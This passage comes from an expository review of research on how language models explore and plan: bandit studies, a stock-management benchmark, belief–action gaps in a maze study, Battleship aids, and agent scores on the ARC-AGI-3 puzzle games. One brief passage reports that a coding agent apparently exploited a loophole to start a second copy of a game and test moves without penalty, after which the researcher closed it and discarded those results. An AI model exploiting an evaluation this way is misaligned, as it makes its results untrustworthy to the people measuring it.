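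*PaperGuide* (2026) repeated the test with three arms on a weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B, also from 2024. The model's reasoning identified the right arm in only 13.7% of steps, which is worse than guessing, so it probably often failed to produce usable scores. When its reasoning was right, it chose the correct action 41.6% of the time. Size still matters in newer model families. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) found that 8-billion-parameter models, including Qwen3-8B, explored too little, while Qwen3-14B performed about as well as Qwen3-32B.

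### What bandit training teaches

Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller Gemma models by reinforcement learning on their own written reasoning, with the game's payoffs as the reward. The smallest model's coverage fell at first but ended 12 percentage points higher. When the history was short, it copied the most frequent button 35% of the time, down from 70%. Its average result at tic-tac-toe against a random opponent also rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where 1 is a win and −1 a loss.

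The trained model still left many arms untried. Training with an extra reward of 1 for each new arm raised coverage from about 50% to 70% and reduced regret further.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, studied the effects of such training more closely. They trained Qwen2.5 models on five-armed games of 50 pulls and tested them on games of 300. Some models learned from the game's own rewards. Others learned from UCB, either by imitating worked calculations or by earning a reward whenever they chose the same arm as UCB. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter models. The last column is the share of games in which the player never chose the best arm again after pull 150.

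| Player | Average reward | Chose the arm that looked best | Abandoned the best arm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Greedy | 1.01 | 98.3% | 25.0% |
| Thompson sampling | 1.00 | 85.2% | 0% |
| UCB | 1.04 | 95.4% | 4.7% |
| Qwen, untrained | 0.79 | 65.4% | 0% |
| Qwen, trained on the game's rewards | 1.01 | 91.7% | 4.7% |
| Qwen, imitating UCB's calculations | 1.05 | 95.5% | 6.2% |
| Qwen, rewarded for matching UCB | 1.05 | 97.0% | 9.4% |

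The trained models match the standard algorithms on average reward, but two of them are greedier than UCB and give up on the best arm more often. These failure rates come from 64 games, so 9.4% is six games and UCB's 4.7% is three. A difference of three games could easily be chance.

The written reasoning is better evidence. The model rewarded for matching UCB settled on a formula of its own, which it mentioned 98% of the time:

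$$Q(a)+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N(a)+1)}{N(a)}}$$

The bonus now depends only on how often the player has tried that arm, and no longer grows as the game goes on. Suppose the first arm has averaged 1.0 over many pulls, the second has averaged 0.3 over two, and C = 0.5. If the player leaves the second arm alone, its UCB score rises from 0.91 at pull 20 to 1.14 by pull 300. The first arm's score has fallen to 1.07 by then, so UCB selects the second arm again. Under the learned formula, the second arm's score stays at 0.67 for as long as the player leaves it alone.

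Chen and colleagues trace this to how UCB behaves late in a game, when it nearly always picks the arm that looks best. A model rewarded for agreeing with UCB can therefore earn most of its reward by choosing greedily, and the few exploratory choices have little influence on training.

The untrained Qwen model instead explored too much. It chose the best-looking arm only two-thirds of the time, never abandoned the best arm, and earned much less than the greedy player. Its prompt listed each arm's average reward and number of pulls, whereas Gemma's listed every pull. Greediness is therefore common in language models but isn't a fixed property of them.

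### Stubbornness is a different fault

In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), Wang, Ward and Zhang had DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 search for gold by choosing between Planet X and Planet Y 100 times in each game. The researchers ran 200 games per setting. When both planets had gold 25% of the time and the models' output was least random, the models made at least 80% of their choices on one planet in 90–97% of games. After finding nothing, they switched planets only 3–9% of the time.

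A greedy player that starts with a uniform prior and finds nothing on X would switch to the untried Y, because its estimate for X drops to 1/3, below the 1/2 it gives Y. The language models kept making a choice that looked worse than the alternative. Wang and colleagues fitted a simple learning model to the choices and found that the language models updated slowly and chose almost deterministically, so a chance result early on could determine the rest of the game.

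When both planets are equally rewarding, always choosing the same one loses nothing. In a second version, X gave a reward 75% of the time and Y 25%. The models did well, collecting about 73 or 74 rewards in their better settings, compared with the 75 expected from always choosing X. But they almost always began with X in both versions, and that bias raised their scores in this one. A version in which Y was the better planet would have been more informative. The models also had to answer with a single character, so they could not write out any reasoning.

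Choi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, found a similar pattern in models that had to delegate arithmetic questions to one of two partners. One partner answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%. In 30 games of 50 rounds each, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 mostly settled on one partner within a few rounds and stayed with it, even though it was often the worse one. UCB mostly chose the better partner.

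Prompting didn't fix this. In larger tests where several agents consulted each other, models told to balance exploration and exploitation often did worse than agents that chose partners at random. Results improved substantially when an external program chose the partner and gave a bonus to partners it was uncertain about.

### When greed is good enough

These results don't show that the models lost much. In the partner game, always choosing the better partner gives 30 correct answers on average, while picking one at random and never switching gives 27.5. A player who tests each partner ten times and then keeps the one with more correct answers averages about 28, which is half an answer better than picking at random. The gain is small because the test phase loses one answer on average and the worse partner still scores higher in the tests about a third of the time.

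Over 500 rounds, the coin toss loses 25 answers on average, while testing each partner a hundred times and then committing to one loses about 12. A model that looks reckless in a long game may therefore be close to optimal in a short one.

Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, make this argument in general. They score an arm with S successes in N pulls as

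$$\frac{S+\alpha}{N+\beta}$$

and always take the highest score. The constants α and β act like invented earlier results. With both at zero, an arm that fails on its first pull scores 0 and gets another chance only if every other arm scores 0 too. With both at 3, it scores 3/4. If the other arm has succeeded 6 times in 10, it scores 9/13, or about 0.69, and the greedy player goes back to the arm that failed.

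Their analysis divides regret into the loss from settling on a worse arm, which grows with the length of the game, and the loss from retrying bad arms, which doesn't. More optimism reduces the loss from settling exponentially but increases the loss from retrying. In their simulations, the greedy rule with well-chosen constants matches or beats Thompson sampling and more elaborate algorithms. Optimism replaces the look-ahead used in expectimax, but someone has to choose how strong it should be.

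An informed prior can also make exploration pointless. Suppose the player at the two-armed machine has already seen B pay 9 times in 18 pulls. One more success would raise the player's estimate of B's payout probability to 11/21, or 0.52, still below A's 0.55. With two pulls left, no result from pulling B first could change the second choice, so the Bayes-optimal player pulls A twice.

This reply bears on Schmied and colleagues' results, in which the larger Gemma models had lower regret than UCB after 50 presses with 20 arms. The researchers call this an artefact of the short game, because UCB uses 20 of its 50 presses to try each arm once. But in a game of that length, trying only some of the arms, as the models did, was the better policy. UCB is a poor stand-in for the Bayes-optimal policy when there are few presses.

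Even so, the reply doesn't justify every failure. The Gemma model was instructed to follow UCB and calculated which action UCB recommended, but then chose a different one. The greedy choice may have earned more, but the model hadn't calculated that it would.

### Newer models managing a warehouse

*STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) has a language model manage an electronics importer's stock for 26 weeks. Sea freight costs $4 a unit and usually takes three weeks, air freight costs $15 a unit and arrives the next week, and each unit of unmet demand costs $20. Six hidden problems can occur, including a blocked port, a failing supplier and a change in demand, and each produces noisy symptoms on a weekly dashboard. The model must write down its view of the situation before every order.

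The reference player sees only the same dashboard as the model. It keeps exact Bayesian probabilities for each hidden factor, simulates about 200 possible futures and picks the cheapest option from a short list. The baseline is a simple restocking rule that ignores every symptom. A model's skill score is 0 if it spends as much as the simple rule and 1 if it spends as little as the reference. In one game the simple rule spent $9,101, the reference $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, so Sonnet's score was 562/2,169, or 0.26.

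| Model | Hidden problems it named | Average delay (weeks) | Skill score | Games cheaper than the simple rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.62 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | −0.13 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | −0.23 | 28 of 50 |

All four models detected the problems about equally well, but two performed worse overall than a rule that doesn't detect problems at all. Some responses did too little and others did too much. In one game, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly identified a blocked port and stopped ordering by sea. But it counted 104 units in transit as if they would soon arrive, though many were stuck behind the blockage, while its shelves stood empty for weeks. In another game, DeepSeek-V4-Pro responded to a two-week canal closure with air freight, a four-week price lock and large orders,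 and was still paying for them after the canal reopened. Neither mistake is greedy in the bandit sense, since overpaying for protection gives up money now for a later benefit.

Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models fail at control rather than at estimating the state of the world, which is probably too strong. Their detection measure doesn't penalise false alarms in calm weeks, so a model that reported every problem every week would get a perfect score and would also overspend. The two weakest models were the fastest to name problems, which fits over-reporting as well as it fits Deb and Krishnan's explanation. Naming a problem is also easier than predicting how long it will last, and the right response to a canal closure depends mostly on its duration. The reference player had the true probabilities for how long a closure would last, while the models had only a description in words.

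*Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) separates knowing from doing more directly, by asking the model factual questions about the same situation in which it must act. It found that the knowing–doing gap was the largest source of error for every strong system tested, including a reasoning model. Depending on the system and the situation, the gap arose because the model failed to combine facts it had right, followed an irrelevant cue, or picked the wrong next subgoal.

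Evidence on the latest models is thinner. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026) reports that agents divide noisy measurements badly between testing new options and retesting old ones. Its five models included GPT-6.1 Sol, released in September 2026, and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the prompt didn't mention measurement error, and the models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so the results are weak evidence of how they perform when they reason at length.

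### Intending to explore without managing it

A model might stay close to what it knows because it has little tendency to explore, or because it can't tell where exploration would help. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found evidence for the second explanation. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose experiments from seven real datasets. In one dataset, each chemical recipe combines one each of 4 bases, 12 ligands, 4 solvents, 3 concentrations and 3 temperatures, for 1,728 recipes in total. The model can test 50 of them, five at a time.

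The models mentioned exploration in 92% of their reasoning traces. Another language model rated how strongly each trace expressed an intention to explore, and the researchers compared these ratings with the experiments chosen afterwards. The ratings did not correlate with how many ingredients differed from those in recipes already tested, and correlated only weakly with how much new ground the batch covered. The models stayed closer to their earlier experiments than almost any statistical method did, and written reasoning made them stay even closer.

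Telling the models to explore changed none of the exploration measures. Giving them a statistical tool that estimated the uncertainty of each untested recipe helped, and their choices began to follow their stated intentions. Hiding the list of past results, so that the models could learn from the data only through the tool, made their choices follow those intentions more closely. Akke and colleagues call the problem a gap between intention and ability, and conclude that past results in the prompt make the models favour familiar options.

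Some of that improvement comes from the tool, which suggests candidates as well as estimating uncertainty, and the model has little else to use when the history is hidden. More exploration also didn't reliably lead to better recipes. The tool didn't consistently improve performance, and the effect of hiding the history varied too much to measure with seven datasets.

The models' beliefs were faulty too, so poor planning alone doesn't explain their poor choices. In tests based on the martingale property, which Falck and colleagues had checked on coin flips, all five models overreacted to new results, most of all to the first batch. To calculate the value of information, a planner must know how uncertain it is about each option, and the models seemed unable to judge that.

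### Dividing the loss between belief and action

The belief–action gap accounts for only part of the loss from a bad decision. Okcu and colleagues also measured the rest in their maze study, which covered 3,194 decisions by gpt-oss-20b over 200 attempts. They used beliefs decoded from the model's activations and values inferred from its moves.

The total expected loss is how much worse the chosen move does, on average, than the best move in each state the model might be in. It is the sum of the belief–action gap and the value of perfect information, which is what the model would gain on average by learning its true state before it moved.

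Suppose the model believes it is in cell P with probability 0.6 and in cell Q with probability 0.4. Moving up is worth 1 in P and 0 in Q, and moving down is worth 0 in P and 1 in Q. The expected value is therefore 0.6 for moving up and 0.4 for moving down. If the model moves down, its total expected loss compared with knowing its cell is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Of this, 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 is the belief–action gap, because moving up was better by the model's own beliefs. The remaining 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 is the value of perfect information, which the model could not have recovered by choosing a different move.

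The researchers measured these quantities twice for each decision, once with the model forced to move at once and once after it had reasoned.

| Quantity | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total expected loss | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Uncertainty of decoded beliefs (entropy) | 1.494 | 2.085 |

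Reasoning reduced the gap by about 43%, but the decoded beliefs became much less precise. The probe's best guess of the model's position was right or one cell off in 95.5% of held-out cases before reasoning and 60.8% afterwards.

Part of the reduction in the gap may come from how it is measured. Vaguer beliefs tend to bring the values of all moves closer together, which shrinks the gap even if the model's choices don't improve. If the beliefs in the example become 50–50, up and down are worth the same, and the gap is zero whichever way the model moves. Comparing each figure with the gap for a random move under the same beliefs would show how much of the reduction comes from better choices.

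The inferred values also predict moves poorly. They correctly predicted 29.2% of held-out moves before reasoning and 45.2% afterwards, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions. A move can appear to go against the model's values because the method inferred those values incorrectly, and this was more likely before reasoning. The study also covers only one small model in one layout of a fully visible maze. No move could reveal anything hidden, so "value of perfect information" here describes uncertainty in the decoding rather than a reason to explore.

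Other parts of the study avoid these problems because they don't use the inferred values. The researchers interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose immediately. Its preferred move changed six times on average and then settled about halfway through the reasoning. When the preference changed, the model's answers to direct questions about its current state became right or wrong at the same moment in only 14 of 682 cases. In 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a bad one, all the answers stayed correct.

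The model's written reasoning strongly influenced its move. When the researchers added a sentence claiming that the second-choice move was correct, the model switched every time its confidence in its first choice was below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases even when it was above 95%. Adjusting the activations towards a chosen move succeeded 3.6% of the time, no better than a random adjustment. A single added sentence in the reasoning can therefore override a correct belief.

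### Adding the missing calculation

If a model fails at one step between evidence and action, a program could perform that step for it. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) did this in a version of Battleship. A captain has up to 40 shots to find ships hidden on an 8-by-8 board, and can ask up to 15 yes-or-no questions of a partner who can see the ships. The researchers generated many boards consistent with the evidence so far and used them to build three separate aids.

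The first aid improves the questions. The language model suggests several, and the program picks the one with the highest expected information gain. If p is the probability of a true "yes" and the partner answers wrongly with probability ε, the gain is

$$H\big(\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)\,p\big)-H(\varepsilon)$$

where H is the entropy, in bits, of a yes-or-no outcome with the given probability. With ε = 0.1, a question that splits the possibilities evenly is worth 0.53 bits, and one with a 10% chance of "yes" is worth 0.21. A question whose answer is already certain is worth nothing, and 18.5% of the questions from Llama-4-Scout, the weakest model, were of this kind.

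Another aid fires at the square that contains a ship on the largest share of the generated boards. The last aid looks one step ahead to decide whether to ask a question or shoot. For example, if the best shot now has a 30% chance of hitting, and a question would raise the next shot's chance to 50% on average, the program asks, because the later shot is still better after a small discount for delay.

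| Captain | Targeting score (F1) |
| --- | --- |
| Llama-4-Scout alone | 0.367 |
| Llama-4-Scout with all three aids | 0.764 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.450 |
| GPT-4o with all three aids | 0.782 |
| GPT-5 alone | 0.716 |

The weaker models went from losing to GPT-5 to beating it in about two-thirds of matched games, and they beat human players in more than four-fifths. But better questions alone raised their scores by only 0.02 or 0.03, because the models couldn't use the extra information they obtained. Most of the gain must have come from the other two aids, and Grand and colleagues stress the one that chooses shots. It is entirely greedy, taking the best shot for the current probabilities, and it works because those probabilities are right.

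The aids therefore improved prediction at least as much as planning. A model that can't combine ten answers into a map of likely ship positions will shoot badly no matter how well it explores. Looking one step ahead did help with timing. Without it, Llama-4-Scout tended to use up all its questions at the start, while people and GPT-5 saved some for later.

GPT-5 did not improve significantly with the question and shot aids, and the researchers didn't test the third aid on it because of the expense. They suggest that GPT-5 may already do something equivalent in its own reasoning. Gemma 2's greedy habits are therefore a poor guide to how a strong reasoning model behaves, at least in a game whose rules the model knows. The aids also depend on known rules, because a programmer had to write the code that generates possible boards, and that requires already knowing what the hidden world can look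 like.

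## Agents in games whose rules they must discover

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small puzzle games in which, unlike in Battleship, the player has to discover the rules. The player gets no instructions, isn't told the goal, and loses points for needing more actions than a typical successful human. An agent therefore has to learn a model of the game, decide which experiments are worth the actions they use, and plan with what it has learned.

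### How ARC Prize scores a game

In the games of *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells on each turn and presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Each has at least six levels, starting with an easy one, and later levels require the player to combine what they learned in earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept a game only if at least two of them finished it without having seen it before.

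The foundation published 25 of the games. It keeps 55 hidden for testing commercial models and another 55 hidden for its competition. The hidden games are harder than the published ones and mostly use different mechanics.

The score for a level compares the agent's number of actions, a, with h, the median number among the people who completed that level:

$$S=\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

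If the human baseline on a level is 10 actions and the agent takes 100, it earns (10/100)<sup>2</sup> = 0.01, or 1%. Taking twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%. In official tests, ARC Prize stops an agent after five times the baseline, when finishing the level would still earn 4%. Later levels carry more weight, so an agent that finishes all but the last level of a five-level game can earn at most 10/15 of the points, or 67%.

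The score counts only actions in the game and, like the definition of AIXI, leaves out computation. An agent can reason, write programs and run simulations for as long as its developer will pay for them, so it gains by replacing trial and error with look-ahead whenever it has a reliable model.

### Scores from March to December

When ARC Prize released the games in March 2026, the best language model scored 0.50%. By the end of June, the record was 1.5%, according to Karten's *Continual Harness*. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in July, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% later that month.

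ARC Prize then tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September with two harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that supplies its memory, tools and action loop. With the standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) gives the results that the foundation announced on 4 December.

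| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June | 1.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

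Tufa Labs won the separate competition for open-source programs with 72.56%.

### Wrong theories in the spring models

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded runs by the two models, which scored 0.43% and 0.18% respectively. Their most common failure was noticing what an action did without turning that observation into a rule they could use. In one game, the player has to turn a bucket and dip it in paint to copy a pattern. By its sixth move, Opus 4.7 had seen that one action turned the bucket and another poured or dipped the paint, but it never combined the two.

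The models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5 thought a game about combinations of keys was Breakout and wasted actions testing that idea. Sometimes a model won a level despite misunderstanding the rules. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of another game in 37 actions while believing that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but the model kept clicking on targets to try to fill them.

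According to ARC Prize, Opus 4.7 compressed its observations into a confident but wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 failed to compress them into any theory. In a game about mirrored movement, GPT-5.5 identified the mirror effect but kept considering whether the game was Tetris, Frogger or Pong.

These mistakes are mostly in prediction. Opus 4.7 had no alternative to the teleporting theory ready. A Bayesian mixture that had completed the level with that theory would still have given some weight to the true rule, because both fitted everything the player had seen. The games contain no chance events, so the mixture would have dropped the teleporting theory at the first observation that contradicted it.

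### Writing the game as a program

Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, built an agent in May that resembles both halves of AIXI. It uses Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and works in a loop:

1. The agent writes a Python program that predicts the next picture for any state and action.
2. It replays its recorded actions in the program and compares the predictions with what it actually saw. Any mismatch means that the program needs revision.
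3. It rewrites the program in a simpler form, replacing special cases with shared rules.
4. It searches inside the program for a sequence of actions that completes the level.
5. A helper program carries out the sequence one action at a time and stops as soon as the game differs from the prediction.

The replay in step 2 serves the same purpose as the sum over programs in AIXI's formula, where a program that gets any past observation wrong adds nothing. Step 3 stands in for the prior that favours short programs. Suppose a key has moved a block one cell to the right three times. A program that lists those three cases and one with the rule "this key moves the block right unless a wall is in the way" both pass the replay test, but only the rule applies to positions the agent hasn't reached.

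Step 4 is expectimax without the averaging, because each action in a program of this kind has only one possible result. The agent differs most from AIXI in working with one program at a time instead of a weighted mixture of all the programs that fit its observations.

The agent finished 15 of the 25 public games and scored 58.12% with GPT-5.5, compared with 8 games and 41.29% with GPT-5.4. Service failures and usage limits cut short seven of the ten games that GPT-5.5 didn't finish, so its score could have been somewhat higher. Results also varied widely. GPT-5.5 scored 9% on a game where the weaker GPT-5.4 scored 50%, and it took 1,586 actions on the first level of another game without completing it.

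Rodionov suggests that the agent sometimes settles on a wrong program too early, then keeps refining it and using it to plan. Proposed remedies include writing down competing hypotheses, choosing actions that could prove the current program wrong, and having several agents build separate models. All would bring the agent closer to a Bayesian mixture.

In one run on an earlier version of the software, the agent appears to have used a loophole to start a second copy of the game, where it could try out moves without penalty. The loophole shows how useful a correct model is in these games. Rodionov closed the loophole and discarded the old results.

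### Taking the parts away

The May agent combined several ideas, so its score couldn't show which of them helped. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, July 2026) compared four versions. The simplest only had to keep a written description of the game. The next also had to maintain a planner and a program that models the game. Another added regular prompts to simplify, and the last added the replay checks and ready-made templates and tools. The table gives their scores on the public games. The settings "high" and "xhigh" control how much the model reasons.

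| Model and reasoning setting | Text only | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and checked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

On average over the four rows, requiring a program lowered the score by about 2 points, simplification added 4, and the checks added 4 to 5. Going from the weakest model setting to the strongest added 38 points.

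Even these small differences are uncertain, because each version played each game only once. In its best setting, the full version scored 4.8% on a game where the text-only version scored 90.6%. A single gap of that size lowers an average over 25 games by more than 3 points. The full version still came first in all four rows, but it used roughly two to three times as many tokens as the text-only version.

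The text-only agent could still write and run short Python programs when useful, so the comparison measures the value of having to maintain a complete model as code rather than the value of being able to run code.

Rodionov then ran slightly updated text-only and full versions with GPT-5.6 Sol. At the highest reasoning setting, both finished all 183 levels.

| Player | Score | Total actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
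| Human baseline | – | 17,135 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, text only | 96.0 | 10,111 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, checked program | 98.8 | 7,758 |

Rodionov concludes that a strong enough model can complete these games efficiently without the imposed program, simplification or checks. But the version with the checked program used 23% fewer actions. The score hardly reflects this, because beating the human figure adds little to it. For the study of planning, the saving in actions may be the more important result, although it comes from one run of each version, and the version with the checked program used more than three times as many tokens.

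Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, describe a similar system called Schema. It turns the picture into objects and variables, writes the game's rules as a program, tests the program against the record and uses it to plan. It scored 98.98% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Both figures include second attempts. For the first, Opus 4.8 played every game, Fable 5 replayed those with a score below 80, and the better score counted. The Sol result used the same rule, with more reasoning on the second attempt. The benchmark is meant to measure first contact with a game, so discarding unlucky runs inflates the scores.

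Schema's score also doesn't show that its programs were responsible for it. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* cites research on PRO-LONG, a simpler system that logs everything that has happened and lets the model look up the relevant parts. PRO-LONG reached scores similar to Schema's with about a fifth as many billed tokens.

### How much of the gain is memory?

OpenAI's staff were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve open problems in mathematics but scored 7.8% on puzzle games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the standard harness. The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and left only its past moves and brief notes. It also removed the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Each picture of the game contains 4,096 cells, so the model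 could see at most about 42 pictures at a time, while the typical successful human needed at least 300 actions on nine of the public levels.

OpenAI changed two settings, one to retain the model's reasoning and the other to summarise old messages instead of deleting them. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

This finding also affects how to interpret the spring failures. GPT-5.5 kept reconsidering what kind of game it was playing, which a model that can't see its earlier reasoning has to do to some extent. Forgetting is less likely to explain Opus 4.7's failures, because it held on to its wrong theories.

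Other developers gave the models a computer as well as a better memory. According to a Chinese news report (凤凰网, *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子*, 2026), Jeremy Berman gave Claude Opus 5 an ordinary coding environment, a command for acting in the game and a log of events. He didn't tell it to build a model or write a search program. Opus 5 scored 96.2% on the public games, or 99.3% with two attempts at each. NVIDIA (2026) reports that the same model scored 100% in NVIDIA's own agent system.

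GPT-5.6 Sol has played the 25 public games in enough different harnesses for a rough comparison.

| What surrounded GPT-5.6 Sol | Reasoning setting | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard harness | max | 13.3% |
| Retained reasoning and summaries | max | 38.3% |
| Berman's coding environment | xhigh | 73.7% |
| Rodionov's text-only agent | xhigh | 92.3% |
| Rodionov's agent with a checked program | xhigh | 99.0% |

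Better memory accounts for 25 points, and access to a computer probably accounts for much of the next 35. The checked program adds about 7 more. Only this last step is a controlled comparison, because different people ran the other tests, with different prompts and limits on the number of actions. The order of the additions also matters, because the score had little room left to improve when the checked program was added.

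GPT-6 Astra depends even more clearly on memory. With the Provider Adapter, its score stays between 96.7% and 99.9% at every reasoning setting, including "none". With the standard harness, it ranges from 17.5% to 62.7%, and more reasoning usually helps. This is probably because a model without its earlier thoughts has to work the game out again before each action, so more reasoning partly makes up for the missing memory.

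### The models Astra wrote for itself

Astra built symbolic models of the games without being told to. In the standard harness, it wrote its notes in a shorthand it invented for each game. In a game with adjustable mechanisms, a short line recorded the level, how far the central part had turned and the length of each arm. Other entries listed planned steps, such as extending one arm to length 3 and then retracting another to 2, with the coordinates of the button for each step. ARC Prize had seen similar notes from other models, but Astra's were more precise and compact.

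ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, where it could execute code. Astra wrote programs to read the board, track the state and search for plans. In a maze with guards, it began with a route-finding program, then added rules for combat and later a model of the moving patrols. It used another program to compare its predictions with its observations. Rodionov's prompts had required much the same procedure in May.

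Astra at its maximum reasoning setting, run with the Provider Adapter, used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that AI systems might solve the games but would need many more actions than people. ARC Prize now finds that once a leading model understands a game's mechanics, it generally acts about as efficiently as a human.

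### Has anyone isolated planning?

None of these experiments removes only planning. Every version of Rodionov's agent could write a search program, including the one that kept only a text description. In Berman's test, Opus 5 wrote search functions for 23 of the 25 games but complete simulators for only nine. A search has to predict where each move leads, so the searches without a complete simulator presumably contained partial models, such as a list of the cells that block movement. An experimenter therefore can't easily remove the model and keep the search.

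A more practical approach would be to test rule discovery and rule use separately. *ARC-AGI-Arcade* (Bedi, 2026) comes close. An agent running GPT-5.6 played the public games and wrote a manual for each. Gemini 3.7 Flash, a smaller model, then scored 96.42 using those manuals. If the manuals describe rules and don't list winning moves, this suggests that discovering the rules is the harder part, and that even a modest model can plan well enough once it knows them. That would fit both the spring failures and the strong results of recent models on planning problems with known rules.

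An agent can plan well in these games without a separate search program. With the Provider Adapter, Astra has memory but cannot run code, so it did any look-ahead in its own computation and the text it wrote.

### How close is this to Bayes-optimal play?

The human baseline is a much weaker standard than the Bayes-optimal policy. Suppose the median successful tester needs 40 actions on a level, and a player who already knew the rules would need 12. An agent that takes 30 gets a full score. Some of its 18 extra actions were probably necessary experiments and others may have been wasted, but without a prior over possible games, nobody can tell how many of each there were. ARC Prize maps levels as graphs of states and actions to check that they work. For levels small enough to map completely, a program could find the shortest solution, which is a lower limit on the number of actions needed.

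ARC Prize recruited the testers from the general public without regard to their experience with puzzles, and OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48%. The baseline is higher because it counts only the people who completed each level.

An agent that plans inside one program also can't calculate the value of information. Suppose a level has two doors, each ten steps away in opposite directions, and only one of them opens. A sign that shows which one is a single step away, so reading it and returning takes two actions. If the agent goes straight to the left door, it needs 10 actions if that door opens and 30 if it has to walk back to the other. With probability p that the left door opens, the expected numbers of actions are

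$$\text{go left first: } 10p+30(1-p)\qquad\qquad\text{read the sign: } 12$$

Reading the sign is better unless p is above 0.9. But a single program in which the left door opens gives p = 1, so even a complete search inside it will never choose the detour to read the sign. Unlike the greedy player on the two-armed machine, this agent has the wrong probabilities.

The agents do run experiments, so something outside the program must decide when to run them, and in practice that is the language model. The competition system in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) makes the process more explicit by having an agent test its ideas about the rules with short batches of actions and keep files of confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses. These files are closer to a mixture than a single program is, but they assign no probabilities to the hypotheses, so the agent still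 can't use them to calculate whether a detour to the sign is worthwhile. The system has no trained exploration policy, and it scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard with a compressed open model. Frieder attributes the score to many design choices together rather than to any single component.

The spring models relied on habits from training when they treated an unfamiliar game as Breakout, and these models could be doing the same. Near-perfect scores on the public games are weak evidence against this, because those games became available before several of the models were released. Astra's 99.9% is much stronger evidence, because it comes from games that ARC Prize keeps hidden. The designers also rejected pairs of games when one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions.

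Developers could still train their models on large numbers of similar games. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper suggests that something like this happened with the two earlier ARC benchmarks. As evidence, it cites a Gemini model that used those benchmarks' colour numbering in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. Such training could teach a model to investigate a new game efficiently, much as training on many bandit games taught small recurrent networks when to try the other arm. The model might then explore well with little explicit look-ahead.

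But a model can't learn from earlier training what a particular key does in a game it has never seen. Astra finished most levels in about half as many actions as humans took, so it must have learned such facts from very few observations and then used them in the right order. Fixed habits can't explain this, whatever mixture of trained skill and fresh planning produced it.

The games are also unusually easy for an agent with a single hypothesis, because each action has one certain result. If a key failed at random one time in ten, a program with the right rule but no allowance for chance would exactly reproduce a record of 50 presses only about once in 200 times (0.9<sup>50</sup>). The agent would then have to judge how probable the record was under each possible rule, as a Bayesian mixture does, and decide how many more presses were worth making to identify the right rule.
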